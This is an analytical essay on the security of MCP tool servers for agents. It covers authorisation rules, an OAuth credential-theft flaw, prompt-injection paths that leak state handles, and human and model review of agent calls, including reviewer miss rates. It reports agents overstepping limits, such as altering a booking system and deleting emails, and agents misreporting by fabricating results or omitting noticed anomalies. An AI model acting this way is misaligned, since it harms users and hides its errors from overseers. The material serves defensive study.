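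Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports vulnerabilities in three official servers from better-known publishers, out of about 300 that the company examined with an AI-supported tool. The flaws included missing authentication and data that unauthenticated callers could read. The vulnerability in the server for the database Apache Pinot received the maximum severity score of 10. Three in 300 is a low rate, although a search of this kind will miss some flaws. Akamai attributes the problems partly to the protocol, which lets developers decide how to store credentials and how much access a server has to the systems behind it.

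### The authorisation rules from 2024 to 2026

MCP launched without authorisation rules, and each later revision of the specification has added some. Dhamsania traces the changes through the official changelogs.

| Revision | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework | Developers chose their own methods |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Tokens with a scope and an expiry could replace permanent keys |
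| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token | A malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another service |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself through a document at a web address | Authorisation servers can see which domain a client belongs to |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one, and keep credentials for each authorisation server separate | A client doesn't send one service's codes or credentials to another |

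The July revision also deprecated dynamic registration, the older method that lets any client register itself with an authorisation server. It remains available for services that don't support the newer method. The Model Context Protocol's new policy keeps deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months, so hosts and servers will keep using both methods for some time.

Changes to the specification don't make existing servers safer. A server built in early 2025 may still follow the rules of that time, and its users have no simple way to tell. Some newer rules also depend on other parties to be effective. Clients must check the name of the authorisation server when a reply contains one, but authorisation servers are only advised to include it. According to draft guidance from the Model Context Protocol, the check gives no protection if an honest authorisation server leaves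 its name out.

Authorisation as a whole is still optional. Zuplo's *MCP authentication* notes that remote servers "SHOULD" use the OAuth exchange. In a specification, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that developers can depart from. A server that accepts a permanent API key or requires no credential can still comply with the protocol.

Developers have practical reasons to stay with keys. The OAuth exchange works in Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Visual Studio Code, but Zuplo notes that it fails in agent frameworks whose settings accept only a server's address and fixed text to send with each request. A fixed key works in all of these. Zuplo estimates that supporting a key takes an afternoon and supporting OAuth takes several days. Trail of Bits found that some of the services behind tool servers don't offer OAuth. The strongest reason to adopt OAuth may be commercial, because Claude and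 ChatGPT admit only servers that support it to their connector directories.

### State handles

The July revision may also have created a new kind of credential, the state handle, which servers now return in place of a session. The model reads the handle to pass it back, and the handle may also end up in conversation logs.

Suppose the accounting server lets the agent assemble a week's payments before making them. It returns a handle for the unfinished batch, and any later call with that handle can add a payment. If the server accepts the handle from anyone, the handle works as a credential. A false rule in the description of `read_invoice` could lead the model to include the handle in its next request to the document vendor, which could then add a payment of its own.

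An attacker could also do the reverse and get the model to use a handle the attacker supplied. The company's payments would then go into a batch the attacker can see or change, much as the altered Figma file would send a user's designs to someone else's account.

The design makes these attacks possible, but no source examined here records one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a close precedent, a flaw in how the official Python development kit handled the old sessions. A server built with the kit identified a session by its number alone and didn't check whether a request came from the user who had started the session. The numbers were random and impossible to guess in practice, so an attacker had to find one, for example in a log. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.27.2, which records who started each session.

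Developers can protect state handles in the same way. If the accounting server records which user created the batch and checks the access token on every call, the vendor can't use a stolen handle. This check does not stop the company's own agent from using the wrong handle when the same user has access to both batches. The old session numbers travelled in a part of the request that the model never read, so a developer used to that design may not realise that the model can leak state handles.

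### The flaw in the official Python kit

In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK disclosed a flaw that could let a malicious server steal OAuth credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports on their advisory.

The flaw is in the first step of the OAuth exchange, when the client asks the tool server where to log in. Affected versions of the kit did not always check the answer, so a malicious server could name a login service that the attacker controlled. It could also name the user's real login service but direct the client's credentials to the attacker. The client would then send the attacker the authorisation code, the proof key and the client secret, a password that identifies the application.

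The proof key normally makes a stolen code useless, but here the client sent both to the attacker, who could present them to the real service and receive a valid access token. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test and says the token had all the permissions the user had granted the application. The client secret keeps working until someone changes it.

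If a person has to log in, they still see a login page and have to approve the request. According to Cycode, the page is the real one, so even a careful user would notice nothing. Applications that log in without a person are more exposed, and the flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for them and 6.5 for the others. Local servers can't exploit the flaw. It affects only applications that use the kit as a client over the internet, hold credentials for a real login service, and connect to a server that someone else controls.

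The fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, came out on 7 September. For the two supported methods of logging in without a person, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the correct login service. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. A company could therefore install the update, see no error and remain vulnerable. It also has to delete registrations stored before the update. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, the company has to replace that client's secret and cancel its tokens.

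The weakness may have been public for months. *MCP OAuth metadata credential theft*, by the independent researcher felixbillieres, had described what appears to be the same problem by March 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists another credential leak in the kit, also from 2026, in which a server could redirect the client to a different address and the client would send an API key with its request.

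Both flaws are ordinary library faults that an update largely repairs, so people who hold the dependency view can cite them as evidence. But the faulty library was in the company's own application, and a connected tool server could exploit it. A company that had carefully limited the server's own credential could still have lost a different, more powerful one.

### A full-access key and a one-hour token

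In the invoice example, the document server needs access to the folder that contains the invoices. Suppose the company keeps that folder in an online storage account, along with its contracts and payroll files. The company could give the vendor a key to the whole account, or it could use OAuth to give the vendor a token that only permits reading the invoice folder. The token would expire after an hour, and only the company could renew it.

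| | Full-access key | Read-only token lasting one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Files the vendor can read | Everything in the account | Invoices |
| Files the vendor can change | Everything in the account | None |
| Time limit while the server is connected | None | None in practice, because the company keeps renewing the token |
| Access after disconnection | Until someone cancels the key | At most one hour |

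A dishonest vendor could use the key to read the payroll or to replace an invoice in the folder with a copy that shows a different account number. Replacing the invoice would be worse than returning a false number to the agent, because an employee who opened the file to check the payment would find the same false number there.

The token's scope prevents the vendor from doing either of these things. The one-hour limit makes no difference while the server is connected. The agent needs the server every week, so the company renews the token whenever it expires, and a vendor that wants to copy the invoices can do so in the first few minutes anyway. A key that never expired but could only read the invoice folder would protect the payroll just as well.

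The expiry time matters once the renewals stop. If the company disconnects the server at 9.20 and the current token runs until 10.00, the vendor has forty more minutes of access. Someone who had copied the token from a log would also lose access at 10.00. With the key, an employee might remove the server from the host in June but forget to cancel the key at the storage service. The vendor, or anyone who had broken into its systems, could then still read the payroll in December.

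An access token's short lifetime may not limit how long the vendor has access. If the storage service also gives the vendor a refresh token, the vendor can obtain new access tokens by itself, even after the company disconnects the server in the host. To end the access, the company has to withdraw the permission at the storage service.

Neither the key nor the token lets the vendor make a payment. What the vendor can achieve by misleading the model depends on the accounting server's credential, so a narrow scope is most valuable there. Scopes are often too coarse to limit the size of a payment. Cloudflare's sample code defines only a read scope and a write scope, and a write scope covers a payment of 42,000 euros as well as one of 42. The accounting server would have to enforce a spending limit itself, or let the agent only prepare payments, which an employee then releases.

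## Whether anyone reviews the calls

An employee who releases each payment is reviewing the agent's calls one at a time. Nobody reviews calls to a library this way, though the payment program described earlier might call its PDF library thousands of times a day. People who hold the dependency view can fairly ask why a tool server should need more supervision than a library.

A programmer writes library calls into the source code before the program runs, so a colleague can read them and the company can test the program on old invoices before it handles real money. An agent's model chooses its calls while the agent is running, often after reading text that didn't exist when the company tested it. Next week's invoice may contain a sentence that none of the test invoices had, so the tests may not show how the model will handle it. Anyone who wants to check a particular call has to do it after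 the model writes the call and before the server carries it out.

### Four forms of review

Hosts use four main forms of review, often in combination.

| Form of review | What the person sees | What can then happen without another question |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at installation | The server's name, and perhaps its tools or the account access it wants | Every later call, if the host has no other check |
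| Standing approval | One call, or a rule such as "always allow this tool" | Any later call that fits the rule |
| A prompt for each call | The tool's name and the inputs the model chose, sometimes cut short | Nothing |
| Automatic review by another model | Usually nothing, unless that model blocks a call | Every call that model allows |

The MCP specification only recommends asking the user before a call, so the host's developer decides which kinds of review to offer. The NSA notes that, according to the protocol's documentation, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The agency found that many implementations ask for consent to access an account and again for each action, while others don't support such approvals.

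A standing approval can cover much more than the user intended. If an employee clicks "always allow" on a payment of 42 euros to the usual stationer, the host may later let through a payment of 42,000 euros to an unfamiliar account. To prevent this, someone has to write a rule that also limits the amount or the recipient.

A prompt for each call gives the employee more information, though perhaps not enough. It might show `create_payment`, 4,200 euros and an account number, but not the invoice and supplier's record the employee needs to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies the possible absence of such information from the action itself as a problem that agents add to the older ones with security warnings. Theft through a combination of tools is especially hard to spot this way. If the model copies a competitor's price into a payment reference,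 the employee sees a number in a field that normally contains numbers.

### Permissions that nobody checks again

The NSA's finding that a trusted server can often change without new consent applies to honest vendors too. A provider may continually make small improvements, and the agency warns that a service that was harmless when the user approved it could later reach sensitive resources "without triggering any review".

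Permissions can also go stale inside the company's own system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

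The Five Eyes agencies want software to verify identity and permission at every request, which doesn't require asking a person each time. A program can check in a fraction of a second whether a server's permission is still valid and whether its definitions still match the stored hash. These checks need no human attention, so there is little reason to do them only once. However, they can't establish whether a permitted payment is the one the employee wanted.

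### How people use permission prompts

Most of the figures on permission prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It asks about commands and file changes as well as calls to tool servers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about those calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 per cent of prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

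Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests they review plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are far broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows nearly anything, because a Python program can do whatever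 the user can.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at some point the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

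These results come from a company explaining why it was replacing prompts with its own automatic review. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than a programmer at work. That is less likely to explain the drop within a session, because they had just as little at risk at the start.

Two independent studies give a less extreme picture. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them, and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited through their contacts and social media, and people may overstate how careful they are, so the true figures could well be worse.

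In the same survey, about 77 per cent of practitioners check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1 per cent) are more willing to grant read-only access. That preference makes sense if the main worry is an agent breaking things by mistake, but it makes less sense against prompt injection, because reading is how the agent takes in hostile text and finds the data an attacker wants.

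Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them. The third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

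People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and the session was short. Some of the seven unrequested actions were fairly harmless. Almost everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only about a fifth allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

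After statistical adjustment, standing rules did about 20 percentage points worse than requiring approval for every action. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say exactly why standing rules did worse, since the three designs differed in several ways and some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended. But the result is a reason not to assume that people who write their own rules will make them stricter.

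Clearer approval prompts might help more than additional ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user can't judge a request to run `python3 setup.py` without knowing what is in the script. A prompt to approve a tool call has the same weakness when the tool's name is the only clue to what the server will do.

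Experienced users seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving each action. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's research, the use of automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users of Claude Code to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Supervision can work well for programming, where users can often undo a bad change, but it works badly for payments because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

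### What it costs to review every call

Suppose the invoice agent makes 400 calls a day, about enough to read 133 invoices, look up the suppliers and make the payments. An employee who approves every call, at ten seconds each, spends about 67 minutes a day doing so. Ten seconds is a reasonable estimate, since the people in Yan's study who approved everything spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

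Ten seconds is long enough to read a prompt but not to check it. Opening the invoice and comparing the account number with the supplier's record might take a minute. At that rate, checking 400 calls would take six hours and forty minutes, and the agent would save the employee little time.

If the employee reviews only the 20 riskiest calls, the job takes under four minutes at the original pace of 10 seconds per call. Even at a full minute per call, they would finish in 20 minutes.

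Reviewing fewer calls can also catch more attacks. Suppose one of the 400 calls is harmful and the employee performs like Anthropic's testers, stopping 17 per cent of harmful calls among the first 50 and 5 per cent after that. If the employee reviews all 400 in one sitting, they would stop the harmful call about 6.5 per cent of the time. If they review only 20, they would stop it 17 per cent of the time, provided it is among the 20. The shorter review is more likely to stop the attack if the selection includes the harmful call more than about 38 per cent of the time.

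These percentages shouldn't be taken literally outside the experiment, but they show that even with perfect selection of which calls to review, an employee who clicks as fast as the testers would miss most attacks. To catch more, the employee would have to spend the time saved by selection on checking the selected calls more carefully.

Yan's study suggests that people won't automatically check calls more carefully when they have fewer to review. In one group, a model screened the calls first, so people saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to them, but they still approved 46 per cent of those actions, slightly more than the people who reviewed every call. A shorter list gives people time to check, but they also need a reason to suspect a call and something to compare it with.

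### Tool annotations

To pick out the riskiest calls, the host needs information about what each tool can do. Since March 2025, the protocol has let servers attach annotations to their tools, including four hints about a tool's behaviour.

| Hint | What it describes | What the host should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It may change things |
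| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, or only add | It may destroy something |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a repeated call has no further effect | A repeat may have an effect |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties or systems | It does |

A host can use a tool's annotations to skip the prompt for a tool that only reads and to show a warning before one that deletes. The defaults are cautious, so a server without annotations should cause more prompts. But the server's developer writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them. A dishonest vendor can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Because users dislike prompts, even an honest vendor has some incentive to favor labels that avoid them.

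According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original discussion of annotations how a host could use information it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling annotations hints and requiring hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

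That rule depends on deciding which servers to trust, and according to the same post, most hosts trust any server the user installs. Once the server is connected, the host may use the vendor's own hints to decide which of that vendor's calls the user sees. The post also reports that no host showed the annotations in its approval prompts, so users couldn't notice a hint that looked wrong.

Even accurate annotations have limits. The document vendor could truthfully mark `read_invoice` as read-only, since opening an invoice changes nothing, but the call still brings a supplier's text into the model's input. `openWorldHint` is supposed to warn of this, but a host that checks only the read-only hint will miss it. Annotations also describe tools rather than individual calls, so a payment tool has the same hints whatever the amount.

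Another model could classify the tools instead. Yan built a proxy, a program between the agent and the server, in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and input format and labels its actions, such as spending, sending or deleting. For 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before, the model's complete set of labels matched the one assigned by three people. When Yan simulated a rule that banned one kind of action, the proxy let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

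This is useful for ordinary tools with missing hints, but it doesn't solve the trust problem, because the model reads descriptions that the vendor wrote. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, and says the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

The company can avoid much of the problem by classifying the tools itself. For the two servers in the invoice example, this would take a few minutes, and a changed hash would signal the need for another review. The company can also use payment inputs and its own records to decide which payments need approval. For example, it might require approval for any payment to a new account number, to an account that differs from the one on file, or above 10,000 euros. These rules don't rely on the document vendor's descriptions of its tools.

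This works well here because the company owns the tool that moves money. If a third party ran the accounting server as well, the company would depend on that vendor to describe its tools honestly and to make payments as requested. The company could still write rules for the inputs the agent sends, but not for what the server does with them.

### Automatic review by another model

In the fourth form of review, a model checks the calls instead of a person. This is becoming the norm in Claude Code, where it is called auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the built-in default on every plan. A project's settings file can't turn it on, so someone else's code can't switch the user to a weaker check.

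According to Anthropic, auto mode first allows actions that need no judgement, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A reviewing model checks the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions return to the user.

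The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the results so that hostile text in them can't influence the reviewer. A separate check scans the results for prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

The error rates vary greatly with the kind of test.

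| Test | Cases | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had asked for | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests in an outside test | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The first three tests are Anthropic's own. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the last, an outside test built around ambiguous requests, so its 81 per cent is not an estimate of everyday performance. That result is consistent with Anthropic's account of the reviewer's errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for instance, might or might not include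 deleting its history. The 17 per cent is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

False alarms are rare. In 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At 400 calls a day, that rate would mean one or two needless refusals, far fewer interruptions than any form of human approval would cause.

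Auto mode also compares well with human reviewers. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw, auto mode blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Its performance stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic reports that among sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

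Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, through tools supplied by MCP. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of how well automatic review works. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09 per cent, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks and left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The comparison is more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, another agent for programmers, where attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time with automatic review and 19.03 per cent of the time when the agent had full access.

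The reviewer can't see tool results, which is a serious limit for the invoice agent. It would see that the employee asked the agent to pay what falls due this week, and that the agent is about to send 4,200 euros to a certain account. The call looks the same whether the account number came from the supplier's record or from a false sentence on an invoice. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named an item, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a result or made it up. A reviewer that could read the invoice might catch the mismatch, but the false sentence could also mislead it. An ordinary program that compares the account number with the one on file avoids both problems.

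### Which calls a person should see

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. It calls 17 per cent an improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve each action carefully. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

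Whether a call needs review shouldn't depend on money alone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), for example, describes an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where third-party services or other users are involved.

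An approval prompt might have prevented this, but only if it had shown that the agent was about to remove another customer. If it had shown only a function name and a booking number, the user would probably have clicked "allow".

For the invoices, the employee could approve a list of payments instead of individual calls. The agent would first read everything and prepare the week's fourteen payments. An ordinary program would then list each supplier, amount and account number beside the matching order and the account on file, and mark any differences. The employee would make one decision instead of the roughly 42 needed to approve every call. Anthropic's figures for plans give some reason to expect that people would read such a list more critically than a series of prompts.

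The accounting server should require the employee's own login to release the payments, because the host stops showing approval prompts once someone clicks "always allow" or switches to a mode that skips checks.

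## Whether summaries hide abnormal results

In most agents, the model prepares the list of payments that an employee approves, so the employee reads the model's account of the invoices and rarely the invoices themselves. Suppose the document server returns invoice 2291 with a new bank account number and a line near the bottom announcing the change. The supplier may really have changed banks, a fraudster may have sent the invoice, or the server may have altered the number. Someone should phone the supplier before paying. But if the model's summary lists invoice 2291, for 4,200 euros, as ready to pay and leaves out the new account number, the employee has no reason to check.

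People who hold the dependency view can point out that a conventional program has the same weakness. If a PDF library returns a wrong account number, the payment program sends money to that account and nobody reads the output. But a programmer can make the program check the account number on every invoice against the supplier's record, while a model that mentions a changed account in one summary may omit it from another.

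### From the server to the employee

A raw result can pass through several summarisation steps before it reaches the employee. At each step, a model or program replaces it with a shorter version.

| Step | What happens | How the changed account can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The host cuts a long result to a fixed length, or saves it to a file and shows the model only part | The bank details are in the part the model doesn't see |
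| Condensing by a smaller model | A cheaper model shortens the result before the main model reads it | The short version has only the supplier, amount and due date |
| A sub-agent's report | A second agent reads the invoices and reports to the main one | The report lists the invoice as complete |
| Compression of a long conversation | A model summarises the work so far, and the host discards the original | The summary records only that the agent has checked the invoice |
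| The final answer | The model writes to the employee | The employee reads "ready to pay" |

Few results go through all five, but most go through the last. Beretta, Carlock and Pease explain in *MCP Tools* that in an ordinary MCP call the model interprets and formats the result before the user sees it.

Compression, which developers call compaction, happens because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, explain that most hosts for programming agents start it when the input reaches 90 to 95 per cent of that limit. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agents often do it well before the limit. Some hosts also replace older tool results with a short placeholder. The version that Salle and colleagues tested kept about 40,000 tokens (word fragments) of recent results. If the invoice agent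 worked this way, the host could delete an invoice from the start of a long run before the model wrote to the employee.

### Three ways to lose an anomaly

The model may miss the changed account number because it didn't compare the number with the supplier's record, or because the host had cut the number from the result. It may detect the change but leave it out of its answer. The result may also be false, and the model may repeat it as fact.

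These failures need different remedies. Instructing the model to report anything unusual helps only if the model has noticed something. Reading the raw invoice reveals a change that the model left out of its summary, but if the document server replaced the account number, it contains the false number too.

None of the experiments described here used a third-party MCP server. The closest ones altered the results of other tools an agent called, as a faulty or malicious server might. The studies of compaction and of coding agents' reports are less direct evidence, and the medical studies are only analogies.

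### Anomalies the model doesn't notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and interfered with one tool call in each run. In some runs the tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

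The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of the runs with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of those with a wrong value. But they also did so in 26.8 per cent of the runs where nothing was wrong. If they raised false alarms at that same rate when they missed a wrong value, they noticed the wrong value in only about 44 per cent of runs. A line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference.

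These figures depend on another model's judgement of whether the agent had noticed, and that model agreed with a human in 86 per cent of the 92 runs that both assessed. A changed bank account is probably harder to notice than most of Kraishan's errors. A hotel bill can look too high, but any valid account number looks plausible, so the agent has to compare it with an earlier one.

Sometimes the model doesn't read the result at all. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents a geochemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. When the simulator's report arrived as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open it in 42 to 60 per cent of runs. They usually answered from another file that they had asked the simulator to write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about one run in ten. An instruction naming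 the report as the file to trust almost eliminated the problem. No attacker was involved, and both files came from the same simulation, so this is evidence about which files models read rather than about security.

Agents also ignore warnings they have received. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72 per cent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Those figures rely on labels assigned by a language model. The sample also contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to avoid failing.

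### Anomalies the model leaves out

A model's reasoning sometimes mentions a problem that its answer to the user leaves out. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent that summarises documents. They altered the tools' results and counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer. Of the search and code answers that repeated false content, only 4.2 per cent included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, whose answers included warnings far more often than any other model's, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

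Two of the models, both versions of Qwen, provide their full reasoning. In the code runs where they repeated a false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 per cent of the time and included the correct value 64 to 73 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite provides only summaries of its reasoning. Of the summaries available for its search runs, 63 per cent mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers contained a warning. The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but they also provide only summaries, so they may have detected more conflicts than the researchers could see.

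Reports by coding agents also leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions by real developers. The agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the actions. Much of this omission is sensible, since few people want a list of every file an agent opened. But the proportion was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer can't tell from a report's completeness whether something went wrong.

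Medical researchers have studied omissions more closely. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure when models summarise patient records. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) gives an example very similar to the invoice. A model's summary described a patient's systolic blood pressure as within normal limits when it was 177, above the threshold of 140.

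A second model that reviews the summary may not help much. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, explain that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, reports how well models tell faulty notes from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. A procedure that listed the important facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the others.

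### What compaction loses

Compaction can remove both an anomaly and the instruction to look for it. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one rule, and the tenth omitted about two. In conversations with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

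*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which a summary omitted a user's restriction on deleting emails, and the agent then deleted ten without approval. No compaction method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the restrictions in the study's set from real coding sessions.

These studies measured the loss of users' instructions, so they don't show how often compaction loses abnormal tool results. But "hold any invoice whose bank details have changed" is an instruction about how to work, and Salle and colleagues found that compaction drops this kind most. Without it, the model may see changed bank details on a later invoice and have no reason to mention them.

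The agents in these programming tasks could recover much of what they lost by rereading their own files. An agent that uses a remote document server can request the invoice again, but the vendor may return a different version. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect an error in a compacted conversation from the summary alone.

### False results repeated as fact

Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models and found that plausible false content reached the final answer 68.0 per cent of the time with web search, 40.1 per cent with the sub-agent and 35.5 per cent with the code tool. Some of this is unavoidable, because people use search tools to find information the model lacks. But the false search results also replaced 56.4 per cent of the answers that models had got right without searching. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit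 the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a false search result.

Newer and larger models had the same weakness. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the false content about half the time.

An invoice agent has even less information to check a result against, because a model can't know a supplier's account number from its training. The test closest to this case used questions about long documents that only a sub-agent had read. The main agent repeated the sub-agent's false claim 94.7 per cent of the time.

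Incomplete results cause a similar error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents through 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3 per cent of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, they did so in 15.3 per cent and usually admitted that they had no answer. In one run, an agent added up only half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750.

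The researchers call this fabrication, which is a harsh term because the agent correctly added up the rows the tool returned. Its mistake was to assume that it had all the rows. An agent could make the same mistake if a document server returned only seven of the fourteen invoices due this week, and it would then tell the employee that it had paid them all.

Models can also invent results without help from a tool. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), coding agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26 per cent of their failed runs.

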